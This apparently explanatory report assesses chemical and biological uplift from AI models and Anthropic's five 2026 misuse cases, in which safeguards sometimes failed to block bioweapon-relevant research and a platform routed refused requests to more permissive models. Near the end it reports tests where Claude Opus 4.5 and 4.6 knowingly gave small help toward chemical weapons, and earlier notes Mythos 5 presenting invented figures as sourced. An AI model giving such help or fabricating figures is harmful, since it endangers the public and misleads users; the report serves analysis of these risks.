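In June, chemistry experts rated Mythos 5's help at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the median rating in biology. Anthropic also found significant uplift for non-experts over a control group that had only the internet. Its chemistry section gives no group sizes or scores for this comparison, so outsiders can't judge the size of the gain. Gupta and colleagues had found no material uplift in chemical planning, but they tested a different model and used a stricter definition.

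The experts also found that Mythos 5 made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones. Its instructions for working at a larger scale were too general for anyone but a trained chemist to carry out, which supports the argument for watching trained people.

Two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero out of four. With only three raters, the result depends heavily on whom Anthropic asked. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticised this reliance on a few people and noted that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. The review still agreed that the model was probably below the threshold for novel weapons.

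### Five cases from 2026

Companies' own records can supplement trials of what people could do with a model by showing what some people try to do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed no other company had published such evidence from its own platform.

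| Subject | What Anthropic saw | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses | A grant application for work at a military research institute, sent through a platform serving dozens of researchers | Blocked the application, though Claude later helped edit related research documents |
| Viruses | Several weeks of study planning and data analysis, over thousands of messages | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
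| Viruses | A complete grant application, drafted with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Toxins | Computational research within a state-supported programme | Mostly did not intervene |
| Toxins | Computational research for a national programme, with progress reports that Claude was told to keep vague | Mostly did not intervene |

Anthropic banned the accounts it found and used the findings to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also worked with partners to take down the network behind the platform and informed governments and other AI companies, but the operator returned within days. The platform also sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them, so one company's strict safeguards may move some of the work to other models.

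The classifiers let most of the toxin research through by design, because they are meant mainly to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in advanced research, and that the only safe way to offer help with such research is to verify users.

The company did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could endanger them. It wrote that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats made possible by Claude.

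Two outside experts who read the account before publication drew stronger conclusions. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly seeking help from AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the research in the first case was meant for a weapon, but that the military connection was concerning. The published evidence supports Klein's position better than Weber's.

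### Why the cases can't measure uplift

Nobody knows how the same work would have gone without Claude. A scientist who drafts a grant application in an hour with Claude might have written an equally good one in two weeks without it, or might never have applied. Anthropic could see the conversation but knew little about what happened in the laboratory afterwards. Its estimate that Claude's help in the second case was mainly clerical is an informed judgement by people who read the messages, made without a control group.

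Five cases also can't show how common such work is. Anthropic chose them as examples, and it can detect only activity on its own systems, not private use of open-weight models. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all of these as potentially concerning, but Anthropic had called most of them ordinary civilian science. The news story also quoted a line about attackers no longer needing to be sophisticated, which came from Anthropic's section on hacking, not biology.

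### Why intent is hard to judge

Much of this research is dual-use, meaning the same experiment could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Secrecy is an ambiguous sign too. The scientists hid their locations, but Anthropic doesn't offer its models in their countries, so a researcher with peaceful aims would have had to do the same. In both toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on location, not for misusing biology. The scientists might have kept their progress reports vague to conceal a weapon or to protect a discovery from competitors.

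Even good warning signs would mostly flag innocent people if harmful intent is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 scientists doing dual-use work wants to build a weapon, and a warning sign appears for 90% of those who do and 5% of those who don't. Among 100,000 scientists, it would flag 90 who intend harm and 4,995 who don't, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would be dangerous. A company can reasonably investigate them all, but it can't treat a flag as proof.

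Researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, and Anthropic notes that most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If such a scientist had been asked what the work was for, an honest answer would have been misleading.

### Evidence on other weapons

Intent was much clearer in some of the conventional weapons cases that Anthropic published at the same time. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic wrote that the people in its four weapons development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. These cases fit the view that trained users benefit first, but they don't show what the groups could have built without Claude.

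The seven categories of misuse in the September account do not include chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that in certain tests Anthropic ran earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons when operating a computer. The tests showed that the models were sometimes willing to help, but they involved no real attacker, and Anthropic did not measure whether the help would have made a difference.
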